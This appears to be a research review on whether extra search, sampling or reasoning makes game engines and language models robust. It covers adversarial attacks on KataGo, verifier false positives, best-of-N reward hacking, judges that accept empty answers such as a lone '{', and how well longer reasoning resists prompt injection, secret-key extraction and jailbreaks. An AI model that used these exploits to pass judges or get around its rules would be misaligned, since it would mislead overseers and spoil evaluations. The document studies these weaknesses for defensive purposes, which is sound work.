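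| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Large failures are rare, but they can decide a game. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move allowed White to force mate.

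More search reduced the failures slowly. Searching eight times as many positions per evaluation cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the check and the size of the gap. The relationship was close to a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. If that line continued, cutting failures a thousandfold would take about 2,000 to 480,000 times as much search, or roughly 800,000 to 190 million positions per evaluation. This extrapolates far beyond the data, and the actual decline could be faster or slower.

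The table's rates also come from positions that were not chosen to provoke failures. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the most promising candidates, to look for pawnless positions where Leela contradicts itself. With 1,600 positions per evaluation, it found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. The advantage was in the serious failures. Gaps above 0.5 appeared in 0.05% of random positions and 0.2% to 0.5% of the genetic algorithm's, while gaps above 0.05 were less common than in the random sample. When Leela searched a quarter as much, random sampling found gaps above 0.5 in only 0.09% of positions, so for large errors, a fairly simple attack more than cancelled out the benefit of a fourfold increase in search.

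These checks are weaker evidence about winning and losing than the KataGo games, because a program can evaluate a position inconsistently and still choose the right move. The checks also miss any error that the program makes equally on both positions, so a low failure rate doesn't show that the evaluations are right.

Stockfish, which uses a form of alpha-beta search, also failed all four checks, with both its neural network and its older hand-written evaluation. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) summarises a dispute over similar tests of Stockfish. Méndez and colleagues found inconsistencies for every rule they tried, on more than 40,000 positions. Martin and colleagues reproduced these at the original search depth of 10 moves, counting both sides, but found Stockfish much more consistent with deeper searches and positions from real games. They also report that every position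 has some depth beyond which the inconsistencies disappear. It isn't clear that Leela's inconsistencies would also disappear at any practical amount of search, since its policy network can keep the search away from the moves that matter.

### Nim, where the network has little to offer

Go and chess are too complex for anyone to know the right move in every position, so Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim, a game with a complete mathematical solution. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. When the heap sizes are written in binary, one above the other, the player to move is losing if every column contains an even number of 1s. In every other position, that player can win by making all the columns even.

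Whether a column is even depends on every heap. If one heap is hidden, you can't tell who is ahead from the others, whereas you can usually get some idea from half a Go or chess board. This kind of rule is hard for neural networks to learn. After training, the value network correctly classified positions as winning or losing about 90% of the time with five heaps, a little over 60% with six, and no better than chance with seven.

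In some positions the search made up for this. With heaps of 1, 3, 3, 5, 4 and 10, the only winning move is to take the whole heap of 10. The four moves that the policy network rated highest all lose, and the winning move got only 3 of the first 1,024 visits. By 65,536 visits it had received more than half of them, and by 4.2 million it had 99%.

In another position, the search never found the winning move. The heaps were 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, and the only winning move was to take seven from the last heap. The policy network gave 97.4% of its probability to taking eight, which the value network correctly rated as losing. Based on the percentages that Zhou and Riis report, the winning move got one of the first 65,536 visits and about nine of 4.2 million. The value network had presumably misjudged the position after the winning move, so one early visit made the move look bad and its low probability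 kept the search from returning to it.

This five-heap game has only 3,840 possible positions. The search ran more than a thousand simulations for each one and still missed a move that a short program could find by checking every position.

In the opening position with seven heaps, the policy network spread its probability almost evenly and the value network rated every move close to zero. The search had almost nothing to guide it, and after more than four million simulations it hadn't identified any of the three winning moves.

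Two control experiments suggest that the networks are the main cause of the errors. When Zhou and Riis replaced them with lookup tables in five-heap Nim, the program's first choice of move was right about twice as often. They also changed the rules so that each player owned certain heaps. Under those rules, the best strategy is simply to take one counter at a time, and the original kind of network learned it within ten rounds of training.

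Their program was small, and they don't claim that AlphaZero's method could never master Nim. A different network design might do better. They also distinguish between a champion, which wins from the normal starting position, and an expert, which finds the best move in any position that can arise. A champion can keep the game in positions it plays well, if the opponent allows it.

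## Does a weakness in a Go program stay closed once it is trained away?

KataGo's developers began retraining against the encirclement in December 2022. Tseng and colleagues tested the resulting networks, along with two defences of their own: nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of neural network. They played each defended program against older adversaries, then used Wang and colleagues' method to train new adversaries against it. The defended programs mostly beat the older adversaries but mostly lost to the new ones.

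### KataGo's training on known traps

Rings of stones are rare in self-play, so David Wu started a few of KataGo's training games from positions that already contained one. At first these games made up 0.08% of the total, and their starting positions came from the adversary's style of play. Online players then found other ring positions that KataGo misjudged, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Wu added them.

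*Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack project's website, reports that the May 2023 network beat the original adversary in 94% of 2,000 games without any search. Wang and colleagues then continued training the adversary against the new network. The retrained adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, with the ring now in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

The same thing happened with two later networks. The second column of the table shows how often an adversary won after KataGo had trained on positions from that adversary's games.

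| KataGo network | Attack it had trained on | New cyclic attack, 4,096 visits | New cyclic attack, more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 6%, no search | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits (40 games) |
| December 2023 | 0% | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 3%, 4,096 visits | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

The 3% in the last row is the win rate of the adversary that had won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network. Wu added positions from that attack to KataGo's training data in February 2024, and three months later the attack hardly worked. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned an older adversary for 293 V100 days. The resulting adversary used larger, oblong rings and won 75% of its games. They stopped while its win rate was still rising because training games against a deeper-searching KataGo had come to require a lot of compute.

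The rise from 47% to 75% doesn't show that KataGo was getting worse, since the adversaries had different starting points and training schedules. But training had hidden much of the blind spot that it hadn't removed, so a test of the May 2024 network using only the attacks it had trained on would have found very little wrong with it.

### The gift attack

The researchers also looked for weaknesses that did not involve rings. They trained a new adversary, starting from an early version of the original adversary saved before it had discovered the encirclement. The new adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, although about 64 visits are enough to make that network superhuman. Training the new adversary took 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

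In this attack, KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two. KataGo would normally take one stone back, but the adversary has set up the board so that recapturing would recreate an earlier position, which Go's superko rule forbids. The capture also saves a group of the adversary's stones that should have died. In one game on *Positional adversarial training*, another of the project's pages, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It started offering these two-stone gifts at move 206, when they were still harmless. A gift at move 344 revived a dead group, and another at move 366 lost KataGo the lead.

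KataGo trained with superko rules, and its network has an input that marks the moves they forbid. Yet Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions stay the same when the superko rule changes. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of its results, he explained that the network may have overgeneralised from similar shapes in ordinary games where the gift does no harm, since the rule almost never affects the right move.

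Wu also pointed out that the mistake shows up within two or three moves, which makes it easier for search to correct than the encirclement. The attack works less well as KataGo searches more. Pelrine copied it by hand when KataGo used a single visit, but failed at 256 and 512 visits.

Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudge the gift positions too, so this was a separate blind spot that nobody had noticed rather than a result of the training on rings. After he added gift positions to the training, the adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network. The blind spot may be gone, but Tseng and colleagues didn't train a new gift adversary against that network, and the cyclic weakness had also looked nearly closed when they only replayed an old attack.

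### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer had been adding positions by hand after each new attack. Tseng and colleagues automated this in their second defence, starting with the 2022 KataGo network and the original adversary. In each round, they trained the network with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the current adversary and the rest against itself. They then fine-tuned the adversary against the improved network.

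Each time, the network soon beat the latest adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It also kept beating the earlier ones, probably because games from all the previous rounds stayed in its training data. Over nine rounds, the defence took 282 V100 days and the attacks took 5,114.

The last adversary, which the network never trained against, still won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The researchers also trained a fresh adversary without access to the networks from the intermediate rounds, and it won 81% of games at 512 visits. Training it took less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the defended network (most of which was KataGo's original training). It won 13% of games without any search, so its wins didn't come only from searching more than its opponent. At 4,096 visits, though, it won only 4%. A second fresh adversary won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at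 4,096.

Those low figures could mean either that nine rounds of training had made the network much safer when it searches more, or that the adversary's own training got stuck. The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did badly against the networks they were attacking, but the ninth-round adversary then beat those same networks, even at 4,096 visits. Someone who had stopped at the earlier results might have concluded that the defence was working. The original adversary also began to beat deeper searches only late in its training.

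The defence also made the program somewhat weaker in ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the 2022 network without this training won 66% of games against the final defended network.

### A different type of network

KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer mostly combined information from neighbouring points on the board. Wu had suggested that this was part of the problem. According to the forum post *Go has been un-solved*, he thought KataGo had learned a way of counting a group's liberties (the empty points next to it) that works when the stones branch like a tree but fails when they form a loop.

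A vision transformer can relate any part of the board to any other within a single layer. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch through self-play, using 563 V100 days. They estimate that with 32,768 visits it plays at the level of the best humans. With 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals, according to the project's page *Vision transformer*.

The original adversary had not been trained against the transformer, but it won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After 409 V100 GPU-days of fine-tuning, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. The fine-tuned adversary also beat a convolutional network trained in a similar way for comparison, so it wasn't exploiting a weakness peculiar to transformers. Distance across the board doesn't seem to be the main difficulty either, since the transformer misjudged a ring of stones even on an 11-by-11 board.

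The researchers don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or some other design would do better. Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), compared a network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers with a purely convolutional one, after training both on human games. Each network played on from 24 positions that already contained a ring, against the original adversary. The attack succeeded in 70% of games against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one. But the adversary was fixed, so the 24% is weak evidence of how the mixed network would do against an adversary trained to beat it. The pure transformer lost 2.5% of its games before an adversary trained against it and 78% afterward.

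### What the defences achieved

The defended programs were harder to beat. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network took 3,671 V100 days to train and the one that beat the nine-round network took 7,337, compared with 2,223 for the original adversary. These totals include training the earlier adversaries that each one started from. Despite the extra training, the new adversaries had lower win rates at 65,536 visits than the original had at ten million.

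However, attackers who already have a working adversary don't have to repeat all of its training. The 293 days of fine-tuning against the May 2024 network used less than a tenth of that adversary's total training compute.

The adversaries' play also suggests that the defences narrowed the weakness. The adversary that beat the December 2023 network built almost the same shape inside the ring in every game, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that few other shapes still worked reliably. Pelrine failed more than 20 times before he managed to copy this attack by hand against the network at 512 visits. He found the next attack, which used larger rings, much easier to copy, and beat the same network with it at 4,096 visits on his third try.

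The variants are hardly different to a human defender, who can answer nearly all of them by capturing the stones inside the ring before the ring is captured. An amateur who knows this can do it almost every time. None of the defended programs could do it that reliably; they learned to handle the rings they had seen without learning the general idea.

Extra search didn't make up for this. Tseng and colleagues found that each defended program needed more search to beat the strongest new adversary than to beat a copy of itself limited to a fixed number of visits, even though the adversary is a far weaker player in ordinary games.

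### Why the general idea is hard to learn

Since both types of network have the weakness, Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the likeliest remaining cause. A program that plays only copies of itself faces opponents that evaluate positions the same way. If neither side recognizes that a ring is in danger, neither tries to capture it, and nothing in their games corrects the mistake. The researchers reached this explanation by ruling out the alternative and haven't tested it by training a program against more varied opponents.

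Wu gives a similar account in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview adapted from a podcast. He uses the example of eyes, which are enclosed empty points. A group with two real eyes can't be captured. As a rule of thumb, an eye is false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. This usually works, but a group that forms a loop can survive with two eyes that the rule would call false. People are often surprised by this at first but understand it after a few examples. A network that has seen very few loops keeps applying what works for ordinary groups.

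Adding training examples helps with similar positions, but there are a great many kinds of ring, which differ in size, in how many liberties the surrounding groups have, and in whether the stones inside are alive. An adversary needs only one combination that the training didn't cover well.

Tseng and colleagues think it may still be possible to protect a Go program fully by training it against enough different attacks, and they suggest looking for ways to generate attacks with less compute. The compute required limited their experiment to nine rounds. Wu is more doubtful and expects that some combination would always be missed. Nine rounds are too few to settle the question, but it isn't encouraging that a fresh adversary needed so little compute to beat the final network at 512 visits.

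### KataGo's networks since 2024

The May 2024 network was the last and strongest of its size, and KataGo had already started releasing larger ones. KataGo's training site lists a much larger network from April 2026. A contributor trained it with the company ZhiziGo, and KataGo now uses it for self-play. KataGo also released transformer-based networks in summer 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights but doesn't mention rings.

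In the interview, Wu calls the problem "still unsolved" as a research problem, but adds that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. The interview was online by spring 2026 but may be older, so he may not have had the newest networks in mind.

Nobody appears to have published an adaptive attack on any KataGo network released after May 2024. Ke Jie's remark about muddled play is at best a hint. The ratings on KataGo's site can't show whether the newer networks are still vulnerable, because those ratings come entirely from games between KataGo's own networks.

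## Does drawing many answers and letting a verifier choose make language models reliable?

A language model that fails a problem once may solve it on another try. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one answer is right. On a set of competitive programming problems, coverage for Gemma-2B, a very small model, rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from GitHub code repositories, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. In most cases coverage c grew with the number of samples k roughly as c = exp(akᵇ), with a and b fitted to each model and task.

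Coverage only helps if something can pick out the right answer. A proof checker can do this for formal proofs, but most maths questions don't come with one. On MATH, a set of hard maths problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried choosing a single answer by majority vote, by the highest score from a reward model, and by a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41% accuracy.

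A majority vote can't pick out a right answer that appears once in a thousand samples, but a good verifier could. On GSM8K, a set of easier school problems, Brown and colleagues read 105 of the model's solutions with correct final answers and found valid reasoning in 96 of them. A verifier could therefore have looked for valid reasoning, but the reward model mostly failed to recognise it.

Software tests did better, though Brown and colleagues found faults in those too. For 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, the tests could pass a program on one run and fail the same program on the next. With repeated sampling, a wrong program gets many chances at a lucky run. (Leaving those problems out gave similar results overall.)

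### Choosing programs by their tests

Stroebl and colleagues measured how often wrong programs pass a verifier. They used HumanEval's original tests as the verifier and the much larger HumanEval+ test suite to judge whether the programs were correct. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per task. The researchers repeated the experiment on MBPP+, another set of simple programming tasks, with 50 programs per task. In one false positive, a program meant to return only the positive numbers in a list also turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests missed this error because they contained only whole numbers.

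When a weaker model's program passed the original tests, it was more likely to be wrong. (As Iyengar found, tests accept a larger share of a strong model's wrong programs, but a weak model writes many more of them.)

For several models, the programs that passed the tests were right less often than GPT-4o's first attempt. Resampling can't make a model more accurate than its passing programs are, so these models couldn't match GPT-4o however many samples they drew. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP+ tasks, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were right.

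Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. They gave a right program a value of 1, an empty result 0, and a wrong program a penalty of between 0 and 8, and they ignored the cost of computation. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero.

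This happens because later attempts go mainly to the hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. In the paper's simplified model for Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy and 42% are hard. Each attempt has an 87% chance of producing a correct program on an easy task and a 13% chance on a hard one. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These figures give the following results.

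| Attempts allowed | Right program | Wrong program | No program | Share of returned programs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% | 83.5% |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 18.4% | 79.0% |
| 3 | 67.2% | 21.1% | 11.7% | 76.1% |
| 10 | 71.4% | 28.0% | 0.6% | 71.8% |
| Unlimited | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0% | 71.6% |

The third attempt adds 2.8 percentage points of right programs and 3.9 of wrong ones. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, it's best to stop after two attempts. If it does more than about five times as much harm, it's best not to make even one. Someone who counts only right programs would see steady improvement down the table.

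The best limit on attempts was much higher for the Code Llama models and Cohere's Command models when wrong programs did little harm. Their false positives grew much more slowly with the number of attempts, which Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain. All the models tested are now old, and people wrote the tests. If a model writes its own tests, they may check programs less well or reject correct ones.

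### Discarding wrong steps early

Sampling whole answers wastes effort when a mistake in the second line ruins everything after it. Beam search tries to avoid this by checking partial solutions:

1. The model writes K possible first steps.
2. A verifier scores them, and the program keeps the best b.
3. The model writes K/b continuations of each surviving solution, which makes K candidates again.
4. The program repeats the scoring and extending until it has b finished solutions.

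Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with drawing b complete solutions independently. With either method, they counted a problem as solved if any of the b solutions was right. They tried an outcome verifier, which estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer, and a process verifier, which checks whether the steps so far are correct. In the main comparison K was eight times b, so beam search generated about eight times as many steps for the same number of finished solutions.

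With a process verifier on GSM8K, beam search beat independent sampling by more than 20 percentage points when each method produced one solution. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about five points. With an outcome verifier on MATH, independent sampling overtook beam search at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

The table shows how far ahead or behind beam search is on MATH, in percentage points, using the model DeepSeekMath 7B. For the last row, the training data left out the hardest level.

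| Problems | Outcome verifier, 1 solution | Outcome verifier, 32 solutions | Process verifier, 1 solution | Process verifier, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, not in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

With many samples, beam search's deficit is much larger on hard problems than on easy ones, even though it is supposed to help most on hard problems, where right answers are rare. Yu, Li and Wang suggest that the process verifier's worse results may be due to its noisy training data.

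To find the cause, they examined failed searches that used the outcome verifier with b = 8 and K = 64. They had the model finish each partial solution several times, and called it valid if any attempt reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, depending on the model and problem set, the search at some step discarded all the valid partial solutions it had. In the rest, the model hadn't produced a valid one. These percentages may be somewhat too high, since a flawed partial solution can reach the right answer by luck.

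Monte Carlo tree search can return to a move it has neglected, but beam search can't recover a solution it has discarded. Independent sampling doesn't discard any solutions early. But its advantage in this comparison is only in coverage, and some of that advantage will disappear if the same poor verifier is the only way to choose among the 32 solutions.

Relying less on the verifier helped. Yu, Li and Wang randomly chose which candidates to keep, favoring those with higher scores. This raised the share of steps at which at least one valid solution survived by about 2 percentage points on GSM8K and by up to 12 on unfamiliar MATH problems. On the hardest unfamiliar problems, the best setting came closest to ignoring the scores. They measured this one step at a time and didn't report how many more problems full searches would solve.

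The models and verifiers each had about 7 billion parameters. Yu, Li and Wang note that larger verifiers with more training data might make fewer of these errors, so the crossover at 4 or 16 solutions may not apply to the much stronger models of late 2026.

### When the top score stops meaning quality

Best-of-N sampling draws N complete answers and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. The chosen answer's score tends to be too high, an effect known as the optimiser's curse. If the reward model's errors are bad enough at the top of its range, the chosen answers get worse as N grows.

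In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton treated one reward model as the truth and trained others to imitate its preferences. They found that optimising too hard for an imitation's score can lower the true score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) used the same method with 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, the true score rose and then fell as the number of responses to choose from increased, while the imitation's score kept rising.

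They also worked out what shapes the curve can take. Let u be a response's percentile by reward-model score, from 0 to 1, and r(u) the average true quality at that percentile. The best of N random responses has percentile u with density N·uᴺ⁻¹, so its average quality is

∫₀¹ r(u) · N · uᴺ⁻¹ du

As N grows, this average can rise throughout, fall throughout, or change direction once. The paper calls reward hacking inevitable, but its theorem allows steady improvement, and whether the average ever falls depends on the reward model.

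Choosing the highest-scoring answer can go wrong even if the scorer is faulty only at the very top of its scale. Khalaf and colleagues tested a scorer that was exactly right except on its top 5% of responses, where a higher score meant lower quality. The chance that the highest-scoring of N responses falls in that top 5% is 1 − 0.95ᴺ, which is 5% for one response, 40% for ten and 92% for fifty.

Their remedy is to hedge by choosing response i with probability proportional to exp(λrᵢ), where rᵢ is its score. The choice is random when λ = 0 and approaches ordinary best-of-N as λ grows. In the experiment with the faulty top 5%, the best value of λ gave about 10% more true reward than always taking the top-scoring response, starting at around 50 samples. But finding that value requires responses whose true quality is known.

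Hedging has also had modest results with models that control robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it with 75 candidates per choice. No single setting was best at both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations for every kind of scoring error.

Another approach is to distrust high scores on unusual answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on ordinary GSM8K answers. When the prediction is far off, the answer is probably unlike the network's training answers, so they subtract a penalty from the answer's score. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to write the answers and an older reward model to score them. Each cell below gives the best accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

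| Problem set | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the reward model chose a wrong answer from 512 candidates almost every time. The last column shows the results of ignoring its scores and picking the most ordinary-looking answer, which worked better than the combined method on both harder sets. Much of the improvement on those sets came from using the reward model less. The penalty also can't catch a wrong answer that looks ordinary.

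### Judges that accept empty answers

A judging model can accept a response that contains no answer, even when it sees the correct answer and only has to decide whether the response matches it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested this in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) with ten such responses, including a blank space, a colon and the phrase "Thought process:". On a set of questions from many subjects, Llama 3 70B accepted these responses 66% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51% and GPT-4o 10%. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 accepted fewer than 1% on average, though each accepted one of the phrases about 3% to 4% of the time.

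Asking the judge to reason first, or taking the majority of several verdicts, did not reliably help and sometimes made things worse. If a judge accepts a colon as an answer most of the time, taking the majority of its verdicts makes acceptance even more likely.

Newer judges can still have such blind spots, but some are much less prone to them than others. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), Lyu, Zhao and Qin tested judges with 14 empty or formulaic responses to 471 maths problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted a lone "{" on 84.7% of the problems, but accepted each of the other responses on at most 3.2%. Qwen3.8-27B, also released in 2026, accepted each of the 14 responses on at most 1.5% of the problems, and xVerify, a small model built for checking answers, accepted each on at most 0.4%.

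Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal this weakness, and choosing a judge by accuracy can favor the one that is easier to exploit. One of the judges was a small DeepSeek model trained further to verify answers. That training raised its accuracy on ordinary answers from 93.3% to 97.9%, but it also raised its acceptance of the lone "{" from 13% to 63%.

Language models rarely produce these responses by accident. Lyu and colleagues found only 19 among 174,760 ordinary responses from a small model. If they were spread evenly over the problems, a batch of 100 samples would contain at least one about 1% of the time, and a batch of 10,000 about 66% of the time. The blind spot therefore hardly affects average accuracy at modest sample sizes. But anyone who knows about it can submit a "{" directly.

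Retraining the judge can greatly reduce the problem. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting judges almost never accepted any of the ten empty responses, and the smaller one still agreed closely with human graders. The judges also learned to reject punctuation, which is encouraging because the added examples were all opening sentences. But the larger one still accepted a lone comma on 5.1% of questions in one set. The ten responses were also fixed, so the results don't show how the judges would handle attacks designed to fool them, and the Go programs also did well against old attacks before anyone trained new ones against them.

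### Combining verifiers and declining to answer

Several unreliable verifiers may do better together than one alone. Weaver, a 2025 method, combines the scores of many weak verifiers. Iyengar tested it on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, choosing the answer with the highest combined score gave 86% to 93% accuracy with 4 to 64 samples, compared with about 81% when language models acted as judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Weaver reached about 43%, worse than the 46% to 49% from a single judge's verdict.

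Calling the judges more often produced the opposite pattern. On GPQA, taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of using one raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points with 4 samples and 4.8 with 64. On MATH-500 it made almost no difference, because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Neither method was best on both sets, and a user could not have determined from the scores which one to choose.

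A more direct way to improve a verifier is to supplement its own judgement with external checks. *T1* (2025) uses tools to filter out wrong solutions from small language models, and proves in a simplified setting that a less noisy verifier makes best-of-N more accurate. How much this helps in practice depends on how many errors the tools can detect.

A system can also return nothing when no answer scores high enough. Iyengar tested this with a language model that estimates whether a proposed software fix is correct. With one attempt per issue, rejecting fixes with an estimate below 0.5 lowered the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some of the rejected fixes were correct. But this measure counts an empty result the same as a wrong one. If a wrong fix does damage, as in Stroebl and colleagues' calculation, returning nothing can still be better.

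A stricter threshold became worthwhile with more attempts, because a later attempt could replace a correct fix that the verifier had rejected. The right threshold also depends on the model that writes the answers. Iyengar compared two models' wrong answers on MATH-500 and found that, for 16 of 19 reward models, more of the stronger model's wrong answers passed a fixed threshold. The difference disappeared when he set a separate threshold for each model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, but unit tests have no comparable setting to adjust.

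Iyengar's method uses a pilot on a small set of questions with known answers to choose the number of samples, the models and the amount of checking. On new questions of the same kind, it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, so it is a good way to judge how much to rely on a verifier in ordinary use. It would probably miss a blind spot like the lone "{", because a typical pilot has at most 64 samples per question, and the small model in Lyu and colleagues' study wrote such a response about once in 9,000 tries.

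## Does longer reasoning make a model harder to attack?

In January 2025, researchers at OpenAI found that attacks often fail when a language model reasons for longer before it answers. This isn't an obvious result, because the only check on the model's reasoning is usually the model itself.

### Clear rules and unclear ones

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, at different levels of reasoning effort. They didn't train the models to resist the attacks, and in the text experiments they gave the models no hint of what kind of attack to expect.

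Many of the tests used maths problems. The model was told to ignore everything inside a marked passage and then, for example, to multiply two numbers. The attacker controlled the marked passage and tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as 42 or the right answer plus one. The rule and the right answer are clear, so nobody has to judge whether an attack worked.

One attack filled the passage with examples of the wrong behaviour. Longer attacks worked better, but at any given length, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most settings when the attackers hid instructions in a web page that the model had to consult. In a few cases a little more reasoning helped the attacker at first, apparently because the model needed some computation to do what the attacker wanted.

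A stronger attack used direct access to the network to optimise the numerical vectors that represent words. More reasoning helped against this attack on almost every task, though an attacker who could optimise enough vectors still did well.

Requests for harmful information were different. A second language model reworded the requests, and at every level of reasoning it succeeded within a few attempts. Zaremba and colleagues blame the rules more than the model. The reworded requests often showed no harmful intent, and much of the information also had legitimate uses, so answering may not have broken OpenAI's policy at all. They compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law more reliably with more time, but can't settle what a vague law was meant to forbid. (A theorem prover has a similar problem when a formal statement doesn't match what its author meant.)

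Forty people tried to make o1-preview break its content rules, without knowing which of five reasoning levels it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level, about 16 at the middle three and 22.6 at the highest. Going from the lowest level to the highest roughly doubled the attempts needed, so extra reasoning reduced the weakness but didn't remove it.

Those averages don't show that, at every effort setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the longest 5% of responses than in those of median length. Zaremba and colleagues think the model sometimes gets stuck in unproductive loops. They warn that attackers could try to cause these loops or make the model reason too little.

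### When the attacker can read the reasoning

Six months later, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, ran similar tests on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set the length of the reasoning directly, from 100 to 16,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). When a model reached the limit, their program stopped the reasoning and prompted it for an answer. If a model began to finish early, the program added "Wait" to keep it going.

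Longer reasoning helped the open models too. QwQ-32B ignored instructions planted in a document about 35% of the time with the shortest reasoning and 75% with the longest. It kept a secret key from its users around 60% of the time with the shortest reasoning and 80% with the longest. The prompts told the models not to follow planted instructions or reveal the key, so the models again had a clear rule to apply. Longer reasoning made little difference with harmful requests.

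All these figures count only the final answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commonly hide their models' reasoning, but open models and some commercial services show it. When Wu and colleagues looked for the forbidden content in the reasoning, the effect reversed, and longer reasoning was more likely to contain it. For R1-Qwen-14B, the share of tests with no trace of the planted instruction fell from about 90% at 100 tokens of reasoning to below 20% at 16,000. The secret key also appeared much more often as reasoning got longer.

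Part of this is arithmetic. Later text can't remove earlier text, so the chance that forbidden content appears somewhere can only rise with length, just as small risks add up in repeated sampling. If each token has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of being forbidden, whatever came before it, the chance of at least one forbidden token is at least about 1% in 100 tokens and 80% in 16,000.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A key that appears in visible reasoning has leaked, even if the answer leaves it out, and dangerous instructions are as usable in the reasoning as in the answer. In those cases, longer reasoning has moved the failure from the answer to the reasoning. But a model that mentions a planted instruction and then ignores it has usually done no harm, so the fall from 90% to below 20% is less alarming than it looks.

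Hiding the reasoning only partly solves the problem, because some models can use tools while reasoning, before they give an answer that can be inspected. Wu and colleagues simulated this with models that had no real tools. The share of tests in which Phi-4-reason made an unsafe tool call rose from 0% to about 13% as the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. People can also extract hidden reasoning. In a public competition, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal theirs at least 10 times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

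### When the network misperceives the input

Zaremba and colleagues also tested images that other researchers had altered slightly to mislead Google's Bard chatbot. Reasoning helped much less on these. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share misclassified by a version of o1 that could process images fell from 46% to 39% as reasoning effort rose to its highest level. Even that small gain may not reflect resistance to the attack itself, since more reasoning also improved accuracy on unaltered images.

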